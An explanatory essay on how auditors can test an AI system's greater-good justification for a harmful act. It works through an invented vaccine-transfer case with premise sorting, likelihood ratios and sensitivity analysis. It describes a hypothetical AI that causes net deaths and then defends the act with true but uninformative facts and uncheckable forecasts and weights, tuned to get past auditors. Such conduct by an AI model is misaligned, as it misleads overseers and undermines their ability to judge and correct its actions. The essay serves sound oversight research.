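# When an AI System Justifies Harm with Claims That Cannot Be Checked

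## How a greater-good argument for harm can escape checking

A harm justification is an argument that a harmful act was right because its total benefits exceed the harm. People have long made such arguments, and an AI system that controls something important can make them too. Judging one usually involves an audit. In *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), Verma, Padh and Thelisson define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards fixed in advance. The evidence is mostly documents, data and system logs. A harm justification can pass such an audit with every document in order and still give no good reason to think the benefits exceeded the harm.

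In this invented example, an AI system that manages a health agency's vaccine stock moves 10,000 doses from district A to a preventive campaign in district B. The agency later compares each district with similar districts whose supply stayed the same, and finds 12 extra deaths in A and 2 fewer routine deaths in B. Both the system and the auditor accept these comparisons. So far, the transfer has caused a net increase of ten deaths.

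The system defends the transfer anyway, by adding three claims:

- Without the campaign, B would have had a 10% chance (p) of an outbreak killing 200 people. The figure of 200 comes from past outbreaks. This is a counterfactual claim, meaning a claim about what would have happened had the system acted otherwise.
- The campaign raised trust in vaccines, and that trust will save 30 lives (F) over the next 50 years. This is a long-horizon claim, about effects that fall too late for anyone to observe before the ruling.
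- A life in B should count 1.5 times as much as a life in A (w). This is a welfare weight, a number for how much one group's gain or loss counts against another's.

The whole argument then fits on one line:

net benefit = w(2 + 200p + F) − 12

With the system's values, the result is 1.5 × (2 + 20 + 30) − 12 = 66 lives, each counted at the value of a life in A. If an auditor instead gives default values to the premises that the system has not supported, setting p and F to 0 and w to 1, the result is 2 − 12 = −10. Checking the death registers and shipping logs would not help the auditor decide which total to believe, even if every entry were correct.

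### What makes a claim refutable

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known account of what it takes to test a claim. He called a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it.

Popper came to the idea in Vienna in 1919, as he recalled in the lecture *Science* (1957). Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that stars close to the sun would look slightly displaced. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed them during an eclipse and found the shift. If there had been no shift, the theory would have been refuted. Popper could find no comparable test in the psychology of Sigmund Freud or Alfred Adler. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could explain the first by repression and the second by sublimation. An Adlerian could explain both by feelings of inferiority. Popper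 decided that this ability to fit every case, which admirers of the theories considered their great strength, was a weakness.

Popper concluded that confirmations are easy to find for nearly any theory, and that they should count only when they come from a risky prediction, one that people without the theory would have expected to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* also quotes his condition that people must agree beforehand which observations would show the theory is wrong.

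Now suppose district B goes a year without an outbreak, and the system cites the quiet year as proof that the campaign worked. If an outbreak was on its way and the campaign stopped it, a quiet year is certain. If no outbreak was ever coming, a quiet year is also certain. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes the consequence plain:

odds after = odds before × P(quiet year | real danger) / P(quiet year | no danger)

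The ratio is 1 divided by 1, so the odds do not change. The quiet year is an uninformative premise, meaning a true premise that would be equally true if the act were unjustified and so gives no support. The system also never named, before the campaign, any result in B that would have made it withdraw the claim.

Norton (2025) rejects falsifiability as the test of science in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*. An auditor can stay out of that dispute, because an audit doesn't require a definition of science. An unfalsifiable claim can also be true. Popper thought such claims could be meaningful and useful, and the system's 10% figure might be exactly right.

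An auditor needs to know whether anyone could catch a wrong premise, which is a narrower and more practical question than Popper's. A premise is checkable if, were it false, a third party with access to the records could show that at acceptable cost before the ruling is due. The same claim can be checkable at one company but not at another, depending on what each wrote down. Verma and colleagues count poor documentation and missing system logs among the main obstacles to auditing AI.

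### Three ways to be uncheckable

Some premises escape checking because no observation bears on them. District B got its doses, so nobody can count how many people would have died there without them. The 10% figure adds to the difficulty because it is compatible with either an outbreak or no outbreak. Outbreak rates in other poorly vaccinated districts would be relevant evidence, but only if the system commits to the claim that B resembled them. If it insists that B was a special case, with its own pattern of travel and missed vaccinations, those rates can't be used to check the premise either.

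Other premises cannot be checked because the evidence would arrive too late. The claim that greater trust will save 30 lives is an ordinary factual forecast, and researchers could test it, at least roughly, if they waited long enough. But the ruling is due decades earlier. A factual premise can also be impossible to check because a register has burnt or the necessary survey is unaffordable.

People have long argued about whether these cases belong together. *Science and trans-science* (Weinberg, 1972) used "trans-science" for questions that people can put to science but that science cannot answer. A letter to the journal Minerva, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg's examples mixed questions that science is inherently unable to answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The objection also applies to the vaccine case. The forecast about trust may be settled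 eventually, but waiting will not produce the missing district B. On the day of the ruling, though, the auditor has nothing to check either claim against.

Popper had a political version of this worry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought large-scale social planning to a blueprint was bound to go wrong because human actions have consequences nobody can foresee. The objection seems too sweeping when applied to next month's vaccine orders, but it applies much better to a fifty-year forecast of public trust.

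The weight of 1.5 is out of reach because it states a value. A perfect record of every death in both districts, past and future, would leave it untouched. An essay on the limits of science, IAI's *What Science Can't Tell Us*, goes back to David Hume for the general point: science reveals what is the case, and cannot settle whether using a technology is morally permissible. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, gives a medical example. An AI system has to choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and treating one with severe injuries. Even if it could predict every outcome perfectly, it would still have to decide whether to minimise the total harm or the worst harm to any one person. (Young wants to go further and prove that no formal specification of harm can ever be complete. The proof is only a sketch, but the triage example doesn't depend on it.)

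People can give reasons for a welfare weight such as 1.5 and sometimes persuade each other, so the number need not be arbitrary. But an auditor cannot show that a welfare weight is false, as they could with a death count.

### Why a failed prediction can leave the premise standing

Even a premise with observable consequences can survive a bad result. The French physicist Pierre Duhem, writing in the early twentieth century, pointed out that a hypothesis predicts nothing on its own. It needs company: assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and much else. If H is the hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ are the side assumptions and O is the predicted observation, the logic runs as follows:

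(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) implies O. O does not happen. So at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes Duhem's point that when a prediction based on several hypotheses fails, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to everything people claim to know, so it is usually called the Duhem–Quine thesis.

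Suppose that an outbreak does strike district B three months after the campaign and kills 150 people. The system can still claim that the campaign protected B, because it predicted safety only on the assumptions that the doses stayed cold on the road, that nurses gave them to the right age groups, and that the vaccine matched the strain. It can blame the outbreak on the failure of any one of these assumptions. It can even argue that 200 people would have died without the doses, so the campaign saved 50 lives.

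Young describes the same manoeuvre in arguments over AI safety. A test rates a language model's text as safe, but the text later does harm through misinformation. Critics conclude that the test failed, and its defenders reply that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Similarly, anyone defending a definition of harm can dismiss a counterexample as "not truly harmful".

Shifting the blame like this is sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept his mechanics and gave up the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers then tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but Vulcan doesn't exist, and Einstein later explained the orbit without it. Nobody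 could have told from the form of the argument alone which explanation was correct.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper asked whether the new assumption yields new predictions that could turn out false. If it does, the rescue is legitimate, even if it fails. Otherwise, the assumption is ad hoc and serves only to protect the theory. The test is quite usable in district B. "A freezer broke down on the way" passes because someone could check it against the temperature log. "More people would have died without us" fails as it stands. It would pass if the system added a prediction that could prove false, for example that vaccinated households in B fell ill less often than their unvaccinated neighbours.

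A defender of the system could use the Duhem–Quine thesis against the auditor. The figure of 12 deaths in A also depends on a side assumption, that the comparison districts resembled A. Someone could dispute that assumption, then the evidence for it, and so on indefinitely. Popper accepted this. He held that every test has to stop at some statement that people decide to accept, and he compared the decision to a jury's verdict, which a court can later quash. In the vaccine case, both sides have agreed to stop at the 12 and the 2, though these are open to doubt in principle, but they have no such agreement on p, F or w.

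### The failure mode

A harm justification escapes checking when three conditions hold together:

1. Every checkable premise in it is true.
2. Those premises are uninformative: they would be equally true if the act were unjustified.
3. The verdict rests on the uncheckable premises, so that putting default values in their place reverses it.

Let c be the checkable premises, u the uncheckable ones as the system states them, u₀ their default values, and N the net benefit. The third condition is that N(c, u) > 0 and N(c, u₀) < 0. In the vaccine case, the two values are 66 and −10.

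The second condition is the easiest to overlook. The 12 and the 2 would be the same whether or not B had been in danger, whether or not trust in vaccines goes on to rise, and however anybody weighs the two districts. The archive of past outbreaks supports the figure of 200 for the size of an outbreak, but does not show whether one was coming. Checking the numbers and the archive more carefully would not settle these questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same problem with someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples, so rechecking the total will not show which combination the person bought.

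True premises may still influence the auditor. A system that volunteers the 12 deaths looks candid, and an auditor who has confirmed twenty figures in a row may be inclined to accept the twenty-first, which nobody could have confirmed.

Greater capability probably makes this failure easier to produce, though this claim rests on argument, not measurement. If a weak system reports 9 deaths in A when the register lists 12, the error casts doubt on the whole justification. A stronger system gets the register right, which removes the errors that used to expose bad arguments. It can also draft hundreds of justifications for the same act and keep the one with the highest total. The increase will tend to come from terms that nobody can contradict, because the figure for A has to match the register, while F could be 30 or 300. A system that understands how auditors work can predict which terms they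 will be unable to contradict.

The system can make this argument without saying anything false. The death counts are right, past outbreaks did kill about 200 people, and the three added claims could all turn out to be correct. An honest health officer who vaccinates people before an outbreak that never comes has to argue in much the same way. The auditor's mistake is to accept the verdict without enough evidence for it.

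An AI system can make such an argument without intending to deceive anyone. If a developer trains it partly on whether reviewers accept its explanations, and reviewers reject only explanations with factual errors, training will favour explanations that rest mainly on claims that reviewers cannot show to be false, even if nobody plans it. People do something similar without any training. Popper described astrologers as impressed, and misled, by what they believed to be confirming evidence.

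This failure mode is a proposed one, and the evidence for it is partial. Philosophers have long studied the philosophical parts, though they still disagree about some of them. There are also scattered observations of AI systems treating uninformative facts as informative. For instance, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, often took a file named CLAUDE.md in a software repository as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, when a human using an AI coding assistant would explain the file equally well. A brief search found no study that tests the whole pattern, from the true but uninformative premises to an auditor who wrongly accepts the verdict. Such a study would need cases where the researchers already know whether the harm was worth it, and it would have to compare how the same auditors judge justifications from weaker and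 stronger systems.

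## Listing the premises and sorting them by how they could be checked

To find out whether a justification for harm fails in this way, an auditor has to break it into its premises. The order of the steps matters because most of the problems are in unstated premises.

### Writing out the whole argument

The auditor starts with the conclusion. "The transfer was right" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify an alternative. A testable version is that the transfer saved more lives, weighted by w, than leaving the 10,000 doses in district A would have. The system's formula compares only these two options, but the system could also have sent 5,000 doses or asked the agency to buy more. If a central depot had 10,000 spare doses that month, the transfer might have been better than doing nothing and still have been a bad decision.

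Next, the auditor lists the stated premises in the system's own words. A paraphrase can repair a vague claim without anyone noticing.

Then come the premises that the conclusion needs but the system left out. Logicians call an argument with a missing part an enthymeme. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, give the example of someone who hears a forecast of rain and concludes that you should take an umbrella. The missing premise is that people should take umbrellas when the forecast is for rain. The vaccine argument has several such gaps:

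- The term 200p counts every death in an outbreak, which is only correct if the campaign would have stopped the outbreak completely.
- Subtracting 12 from the benefits treats lives saved in B as making up for lives lost in A.
- F counts a death avoided in fifty years the same as one avoided today.
- The formula has no term for trust in A, where people have just watched a health agency take their vaccines away.

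Readers often don't challenge unstated premises. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) describes a study by Lombardi Vallauri and colleagues of Italian campaign slogans. Voters mostly didn't challenge claims that the slogans implied, such as that the Left would bring in property taxes. When pilot versions stated the same claims outright, voters objected at once.

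An auditor can also get the missing premises wrong. Adding a stronger premise than the system's argument needs creates a straw man. Adding "if all these premises are true, the transfer was right" makes the argument logically valid, but Pastor and Oostdijk point out that any argument can be made valid this way. They had their annotators name a recognised pattern of reasoning, such as an argument from cause to effect, and fill in its empty slots. As another safeguard, an auditor can send the completed list back and ask the system which added premises it accepts. If it rejects one, it has to supply a replacement.

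The next step is to split any premise in which one part could be false while the rest stayed true. "The campaign raised trust in vaccines, and that trust will save 30 lives" contains at least three claims: trust rose, the campaign caused the rise, and the rise will save 30 lives. A survey might confirm that trust rose, but an auditor who then marks the whole sentence as confirmed has also approved a fifty-year forecast.

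Finally, the auditor asks four questions about each premise on the list:

1. What observation would make the system withdraw it?
2. Who could make that observation?
3. When could they make it?
4. What would it cost?

The system should answer the first question in writing before anybody looks at the data. "Nothing would" is a usable answer, because the auditor then knows that the premise cannot be checked as it stands.

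### Premises that support nothing

A checkable premise can still be worthless as support. The test is a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(premise true | act justified) / P(premise true | act unjustified)

A premise with a ratio above 1 supports the act, and one with a ratio below 1 counts against it. A premise with a ratio of exactly 1, like the quiet year in B, does neither. "Outbreaks kill people" is certain to be true whether or not the transfer was justified, so its ratio is 1/1 = 1.

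The shipping log also scores 1, since the doses moved in either case. The 12 deaths in A and the 2 deaths avoided in B score 1 as well.

A score of 1 is not a reason to remove a premise from the list. The figure of 200 deaths per outbreak also scores 1, but it still goes into the total.

For contrast, suppose clinics in B had reported suspected cases the week before the transfer, and that such reports turn up in 60% of districts where a transfer like this is worth making and in 20% of districts where it isn't. The ratio is then 3. An auditor who began with odds of 1 to 2 that the transfer was justified would move to odds of 3 to 2, raising the probability from 33% to 60%. Real auditors will rarely have such exact percentages, but often they only need to ask whether the two probabilities differ at all.

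The test needs an adjustment when the system picks which facts to mention. If B's clinics report on forty indicators, a few will look alarming in any given month. The auditor should then ask how likely the system was to find *some* alarming indicator. It would almost certainly find one whether or not the transfer was justified, so the ratio falls back towards 1.

### The vaccine case, sorted

| Premise | Stated? | What would make the system withdraw it | Who could look, and when | Result |
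|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 doses went from A to B | Yes | A different count in the shipping log | The auditor, in a day | Checkable, uninformative |
| A had 12 extra deaths | Yes | Register errors, or comparison districts unlike A | The auditor and a statistician, in weeks | Checkable, uninformative |
| B had 2 fewer routine deaths | Yes | Register errors, or comparison districts unlike B | The auditor and a statistician, in weeks | Checkable, uninformative |
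| An outbreak would kill 200 people | Yes | A different toll in past outbreaks | The auditor, in days | Checkable, uninformative |
| Without the campaign, B had a 10% chance of an outbreak | Yes | Nothing that the system has named | Nobody | Uncheckable: B got the doses |
| The doses reached enough people in B to stop an outbreak | No | Clinic records showing low coverage | The auditor, in days | Checkable |
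| Trust in vaccines rose in B | Yes | Surveys before and after that show no rise | A survey firm, in weeks | Checkable if an earlier survey exists |
| The campaign caused the rise | Yes | The same rise in districts without a campaign | A survey firm, in weeks | Checkable if earlier surveys exist |
| The rise will save 30 lives over 50 years | Yes | A smaller effect on deaths | Researchers, decades after the ruling | Uncheckable: too late |
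| A life in B counts 1.5 times as much as a life in A | Yes | No observation | Nobody | Uncheckable: a value |
| Lives saved in B can make up for lives lost in A | No | No observation | Nobody | Uncheckable: a value |
| A death avoided in 50 years counts as much as one avoided now | No | No observation | Nobody | Uncheckable: a value |
| Trust in vaccines did not fall in A | No | Surveys before and after that show a fall | A survey firm, in weeks | Checkable if an earlier survey exists |
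| No spare doses were available elsewhere | No | Depot stock records | The auditor, in a day | Checkable |

All the stated premises that an auditor can check straight away are uninformative. The most useful checks come from premises that the system left out. Clinic records might show that the doses reached too few people to stop anything, and depot records might show that the agency had doses to spare. Either finding would badly damage the argument. A good result on both wouldn't rescue it, because high coverage and an empty depot still leave p unknown. (How much each premise adds to the total is a separate calculation.)

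### Toulmin's scheme and the safety case

An auditor doesn't need to invent a layout for all this. The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed one in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), and it works well for a single step of reasoning. In the vaccine case, the system might reason like this:

- Claim: B faced a 10% chance of an outbreak.
- Data: few people in B had had the vaccine.
- Warrant: about one in ten districts with coverage this low has an outbreak.
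- Backing: the agency's archive of past outbreaks.
- Qualifier: "probably".
- Rebuttal: unless people in B rarely travel.

People usually leave out the warrant, the rule that takes you from the data to the claim. Toulmin's scheme gives the warrant its own line, so a missing one is easy to spot. The scheme gets clumsy when an argument has fourteen premises and a formula.

In safety engineering, the operator of a nuclear plant or a railway may have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. In one common format, claims-arguments-evidence, the author puts the main claim at the top and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on a piece of evidence. At each step, the author gives an argument for why the lower items establish the one above. If the vaccine case were laid out this way, the claim about B's 10% risk would have no evidence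 under it.

A claim with a document attached can look settled even if the document is uninformative. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, although the aircraft type had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote the safety case had generally assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An auditor can use the tree for the whole argument and Toulmin's warrant at each join, but should also write at least a rough likelihood ratio next to each piece of evidence.

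### How accountants rank what they cannot observe

Accountants have had to live with uncheckable numbers for a long time. A company has to report what its assets are worth, including assets that nobody is trading. Under IFRS 13, the international accounting standard for fair value, it ranks each valuation by its inputs:

- Level 1 inputs are quoted prices for identical assets in an active market, such as the price of a listed share.
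- Level 2 inputs are other things that people can observe directly or indirectly, such as the market interest rates used to value a swap.
- Level 3 inputs are unobservable, such as the company's own forecast of a start-up's cash flows.

The company has to use observable inputs as far as it can, and the whole valuation takes the level of its lowest-ranking significant input. A valuation built from fifty market prices and one important guess is therefore Level 3. This is the rule most worth borrowing, and it would put the vaccine justification at the bottom level no matter how many death certificates the system attached.

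IFRS 13 allows Level 3 values but requires the company to disclose the unobservable inputs and explain how the value would change if those inputs changed. Investors have often priced such assets below the stated figure.

Under the auditing standard ISA 540 (Revised), auditors can check such an estimate by looking at what has happened since the company made it, testing how the company arrived at it, or producing an estimate or range of their own. They must also review how the company's earlier estimates turned out. The same checks apply to the 10% figure. The auditor could watch districts like B until the ruling is due, ask which data and method produced the 10%, or work out a range from the outbreak archive. None of these checks tests whether B resembled those districts, and the system can still deny that it did.

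The analogy with accounting doesn't hold for the welfare weight. Accountants can eventually check most of their estimates against an outcome, such as whether the borrower repays the loan, but no outcome will ever show whether a welfare weight is right.

### What language models can and cannot sort

Researchers have started using language models for parts of this work. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) describes a tool called PEEL and applies it to what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk. Two models each extract the conclusions and premises, including unstated ones, and a third merges the results. The models label every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value.

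Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% depended on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left 42.5% of their value premises and about a third of their causal premises unstated, compared with 9% of their factual premises and 5% of their forecasts. The speakers were podcast guests, not AI systems defending a harmful act, but it seems sensible to look for missing value and causal premises first. In pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk, facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the root disagreements.

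To validate PEEL, two doctoral students extracted their own arguments from 30 summaries and then reviewed those the tool had extracted. In November 2025, one or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains of reasoning. By June 2026, after changes to the tool, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. That is impressive, though a bit less so than it sounds, because the second review used the same 30 summaries as the first. Also, language models had written those summaries, so the review couldn't catch anything lost from the original conversations.

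Feng and Hunter give a language model a premise and a claim, tell it whether the claim follows from the premise or contradicts it, and ask it to write the missing steps. Software turns the sentences into logical formulas, and a solver checks whether the premises contradict the denial of the claim. If they do, the claim follows.

This would be risky in an audit, because the model is given the desired answer before it starts. A capable model can probably find premises that validly lead to almost any conclusion, but those premises can be false. The matching is also deliberately loose. In one example with a similarity threshold of 0.6, "a tiger is walking" and "a tiger is moving" score 0.85, so the solver can treat them as the same statement. That seems fine in this example, but it would be a serious error if "B was at risk of an outbreak" matched "B was going to have an outbreak".

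Other tools check whether a claim is concrete enough to verify. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, had GPT-4o write forecasting questions from scientific abstracts. Grok-3 then filtered out questions that were too vague to settle or unfaithful to the abstract. In a human study of 200 scientific events, the filter's precision was 93.7% for yes/no questions, 96.8% for dates, 89.5% for free responses and 85.8% for multiple choice. Reviewers would therefore have rejected about one in sixteen of the yes/no questions that Grok-3 kept. Precision doesn't count the good questions that the filter removed, and in an audit that error would leave a checkable premise untested.

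A bigger problem is the definition of "verifiable" used in these tools. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to use only a claim's wording to judge whether it is verifiable. The model should reject vague terms and speculation about the future that has no stated condition, but accept claims of the form "if X were to happen, then Y would occur". The system's claim that B would have had a 10% chance of an outbreak without the campaign is specific and conditional, so it would probably pass, even though it is the premise that nobody can check. Language models seem useful for drafting the list of premises, but whether a premise can be checked depends on which records exist, and its wording doesn't show that.

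### The records an auditor needs

Access can make a large difference to which claims someone can check. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) collected 56 safety claims from the system cards, or developers' published reports, for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. An outsider could test only 29 of them by prompting the model. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour, or evaluations that an outsider couldn't reproduce. An auditor with the developer's own records could presumably check some of those.

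The EU AI Act requires technical documentation and system logs, as Verma and colleagues describe. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In any case, general documentation won't be enough to sort a harm justification. The auditor also needs:

- the data the system had when it decided, with timestamps
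- the options it considered, and what it predicted for each
- the probabilities and welfare weights it used then, and in earlier decisions of the same sort
- the model version and the instructions it was running under
- its log of actions, and its messages to and from staff
- every draft of the justification
- registers, clinic records and stock counts, straight from whoever keeps them

The timestamps are particularly valuable because they show when the 10% figure first appeared. If it is in a planning file from the day before the transfer, the auditor may be able to trace it to a source, but if it first appears in the justification, the system may have chosen it after the transfer. The logs are only good evidence if the system can't edit them, so somebody else should hold them. These arrangements have to be in place before the harm happens, but according to Verma and colleagues, developers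 often treat documentation as time-consuming and optional.

### Where the sorting goes wrong

Vague wording is the simplest cause of error. "Trust in vaccines" could mean survey answers, clinic visits or the share of parents who come back for a second dose, and a system can switch between these meanings when the evidence for one looks bad. The prompt in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) sorts statements into verifiable, unverifiable and ambiguous, where an ambiguous statement sounds factual but lacks details such as who, where or when. An auditor should send an ambiguous premise back for rewriting before sorting it.

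Hedging words also make claims hard to check. Moshood and colleagues quote a documented claim that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts". This claim is consistent with a model either complying or refusing. Only a rate of compliance could contradict it, and "occasionally" doesn't specify what rate to expect.

Careful people also sort premises differently. Pastor and Oostdijk had five annotators look for unstated premises or conclusions in 1,482 tweets about Covid and immigration. Their agreement on whether anything was missing was mediocre, at 0.516 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Carelessness explains some of the disagreement, but *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) argues that much of it comes from readings that are all legitimate,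 and that a majority vote discards the differences between them. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a similar pattern for scientific claims. Its annotators tended to agree on clear facts, such as "Exosomes can carry genetic material", and on clearly vague statements, and split mostly over claims with more than one reading.

At least two people should sort the premises separately and keep both sets of answers. With fourteen premises, this takes little time. When they disagree about a premise, they should look for a second way to read it and, if they find one, enter that reading as a separate premise.

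The most avoidable mistake is to call a premise uncheckable when nobody has asked for the data. The system might report that no survey of trust exists from before the campaign, even though the national health ministry runs one every year. It may leave out records that would undermine its argument, and an auditor with a deadline may not look for them. Before marking a premise "uncheckable" for lack of data, the auditor should record what they asked for, whom they asked and what answer they received. If the agency has the records but refuses to release them, the auditor should note the refusal in the table too.

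## Measuring which premises carry the verdict

A premise can be uncheckable without mattering much. If the system had also claimed that shorter clinic queues in B would save one life, it would hardly be worth an auditor's time to argue about it. To find out which uncheckable premises the verdict depends on, the auditor can re-run the formula with different values. This works for p, F and w, because they have numbers in the formula. (The unstated premise that lives saved in B can make up for lives lost in A has no number, and an auditor who rejects it never gets as far as the arithmetic.)

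### Changing one premise at a time

The obvious test is to set one premise to its default value, leave the others as the system stated them, and see whether the total falls from 66 to below zero.

- With p = 0, the total is 1.5 × (2 + 0 + 30) − 12 = 36.
- With F = 0, it is 1.5 × (2 + 20 + 0) − 12 = 21.
- With w = 1, it is 1 × (2 + 20 + 30) − 12 = 40.

The transfer still looks justified every time. An auditor who stopped here could truthfully report that the verdict doesn't depend on any single uncheckable claim, and many readers would wrongly conclude that the verdict is robust.

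Analysts often use this kind of test. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) reviewed 131 papers on valuing the freedom to delay or change an investment, and found that they relied heavily on one-at-a-time tests. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) points out an advantage of these tests, which is that if only one input has moved, that input must have caused the change in the result. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) adds that analysts may avoid moving all the inputs together because the results can range from large losses to large gains, which the client may not want to hear.

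Saltelli and colleagues explain the weakness with geometry. Three inputs can be represented as the three dimensions of a cube, with the analyst's best guess at the centre. Changing one input at a time can reach the middle of a face but never a corner. Every point tested lies within a sphere that just touches the faces, and that sphere fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the cube, so the test leaves more than 99.75% of the possibilities unexplored.

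They make an exception for models proved to be linear, where the effects of separate changes add up. Adding works for p and F here. Setting p to 0 lowers the total by 30 lives and setting F to 0 lowers it by 45, so together they lower it by 75, which is more than the original 66. But adding fails once the weight is involved, because w multiplies everything else. Setting F to 0 lowers the total by 45 and setting w to 1 lowers it by 26, so adding them predicts a total of −5, but the actual total with both changes is +10.

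### Changing premises together

The safer method is to try every combination:

| Premises set to their default values | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| None | 66 |
| p | 36 |
| F | 21 |
| w | 40 |
| p and w | 20 |
| F and w | 10 |
| p and F | −9 |
| p, F and w | −10 |

Replacing both p and F with their default values reverses the verdict, even if w stays at 1.5. Premises are decisive if they form a smallest set whose replacement by default values reverses the verdict. Here, the decisive premises are the outbreak claim and the fifty-year claim.

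Testing the claims one at a time missed them because either claim alone is big enough to outweigh the deaths in A. The same problem arises in law when two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed. If a court holds people liable only when the house would have survived without their fire, neither person who set a fire is liable.

If the system had made only the outbreak claim, the total would have been 21, and setting p to 0 would have changed it to −9. Adding the fifty-year claim made the outbreak claim look unnecessary, though the system offered no evidence for either. An argument with two redundant uncheckable claims can therefore pass a test that it would fail with only one of them.

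The trouble with testing sets is how many there are. For n premises there are 2ⁿ − 1 sets to try:

- 7 sets for the three premises here
- 31 for the five uncheckable premises in the sorted table
- 16,383 for all fourteen premises in that table
- more than a billion for thirty premises

Kozlova and Yeomans warn that even testing every pair becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, and testing pairs still misses any effect that requires three changes at once. A computer can calculate 16,383 versions of a one-line formula almost instantly, but if each version needed an hour-long epidemic simulation, running them one after another would take nearly two years.

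When every default value lowers the total, as it does here, the auditor can use a shortcut. The auditor starts with all the unsupported premises at their defaults. If the total is still positive, no smaller set can reverse the verdict and the search is over. If it is negative, the auditor restores the system's values one at a time, keeping each only if the total stays below zero. Restoring w gives −9, so w stays restored. Restoring p as well would give +21, so p goes back to 0. Restoring F instead of p would give +36, so F goes back to 0 too. This leaves p and F as the set, after one run for each premise plus one at the start. Neither can be dropped from the set, although restoring the values in a different order might produce a smaller one.

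The shortcut also helps when a system has split one large claim into smaller ones. Suppose it had presented the 30 future lives as three claims of ten lives each: more parents vaccinating, more adults getting boosters, and fewer rumours. Dropping three or fewer premises would then not reverse the verdict. The auditor would have to drop the outbreak claim and all three trust claims together to reach −9. According to Saltelli and colleagues, a good method can treat a group of inputs as a single input. An auditor should group claims that rest on the same unsupported idea before testing anything.

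### Dividing the total among the claims

The decisive set doesn't show how much each claim contributes. The auditor's −10 and the system's 66 differ by 76 lives. Removing each claim on its own from the full argument lowers the result by 30, 45 and 26 lives, which adds up to 101. Adding each claim on its own to the auditor's version raises the result by 20, 30 and 1, which adds up to 51. The sums differ because a weight of 1.5 adds more when there are more lives in B to multiply.

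The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved this problem in 1953, for players who win something together and want to share it fairly. His method is to imagine the players arriving one by one, to credit each with what the total gains on their arrival, and to average over every possible order of arrival. With premises as the players, the formula is:

share of premise i = average over all orders of [N(earlier premises and i) − N(earlier premises)]

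N is the net benefit when the named premises have the system's values and the rest have their defaults. Three premises can arrive in six orders, and the outbreak claim adds the following:

| Order of arrival | Total before p | Total after p | Lives added by p |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, F, w | −10 | 10 | 20 |
| p, w, F | −10 | 10 | 20 |
| F, p, w | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| w, p, F | −9 | 21 | 30 |
| F, w, p | 36 | 66 | 30 |
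| w, F, p | 36 | 66 | 30 |

The outbreak claim adds 20 lives if it comes before the weight and 30 if it comes after, for an average of 150 / 6 = 25 over the six possible orders. The same calculation gives 37.5 lives for the fifty-year claim and 13.5 for the weight, and the three shares add up to 76.

About half of the gap therefore comes from a forecast that nobody will be able to check for decades. Knowing this helps in deciding which premise to examine first, but a large share doesn't make a premise decisive. The weight accounts for 13.5 lives, more than the 12 deaths in A, yet without the outbreak and trust claims it contributes only one.

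Sensitivity analysts more often use Sobol' indices, which divide up the variance, a measure of how widely the result spreads when the inputs vary. An input's first-order index is the fraction of the variance that fixing that input would be expected to remove. This method suits a model whose author is honestly unsure of the inputs, but it works less well for an audit. A system could claim that trust will save "30 lives, give or take one", and a range that narrow adds almost nothing to the variance, however little evidence there is for the claim.

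### Switching values

A switching value is the value of a premise at which the verdict changes from justified to unjustified. To find one for the outbreak risk, set the other unsupported premises to their defaults, F = 0 and w = 1, and solve for a total of zero:

2 + 200p − 12 = 0, so p = 5%

For the future lives, with p = 0 and w = 1:

2 + F − 12 = 0, so F = 10

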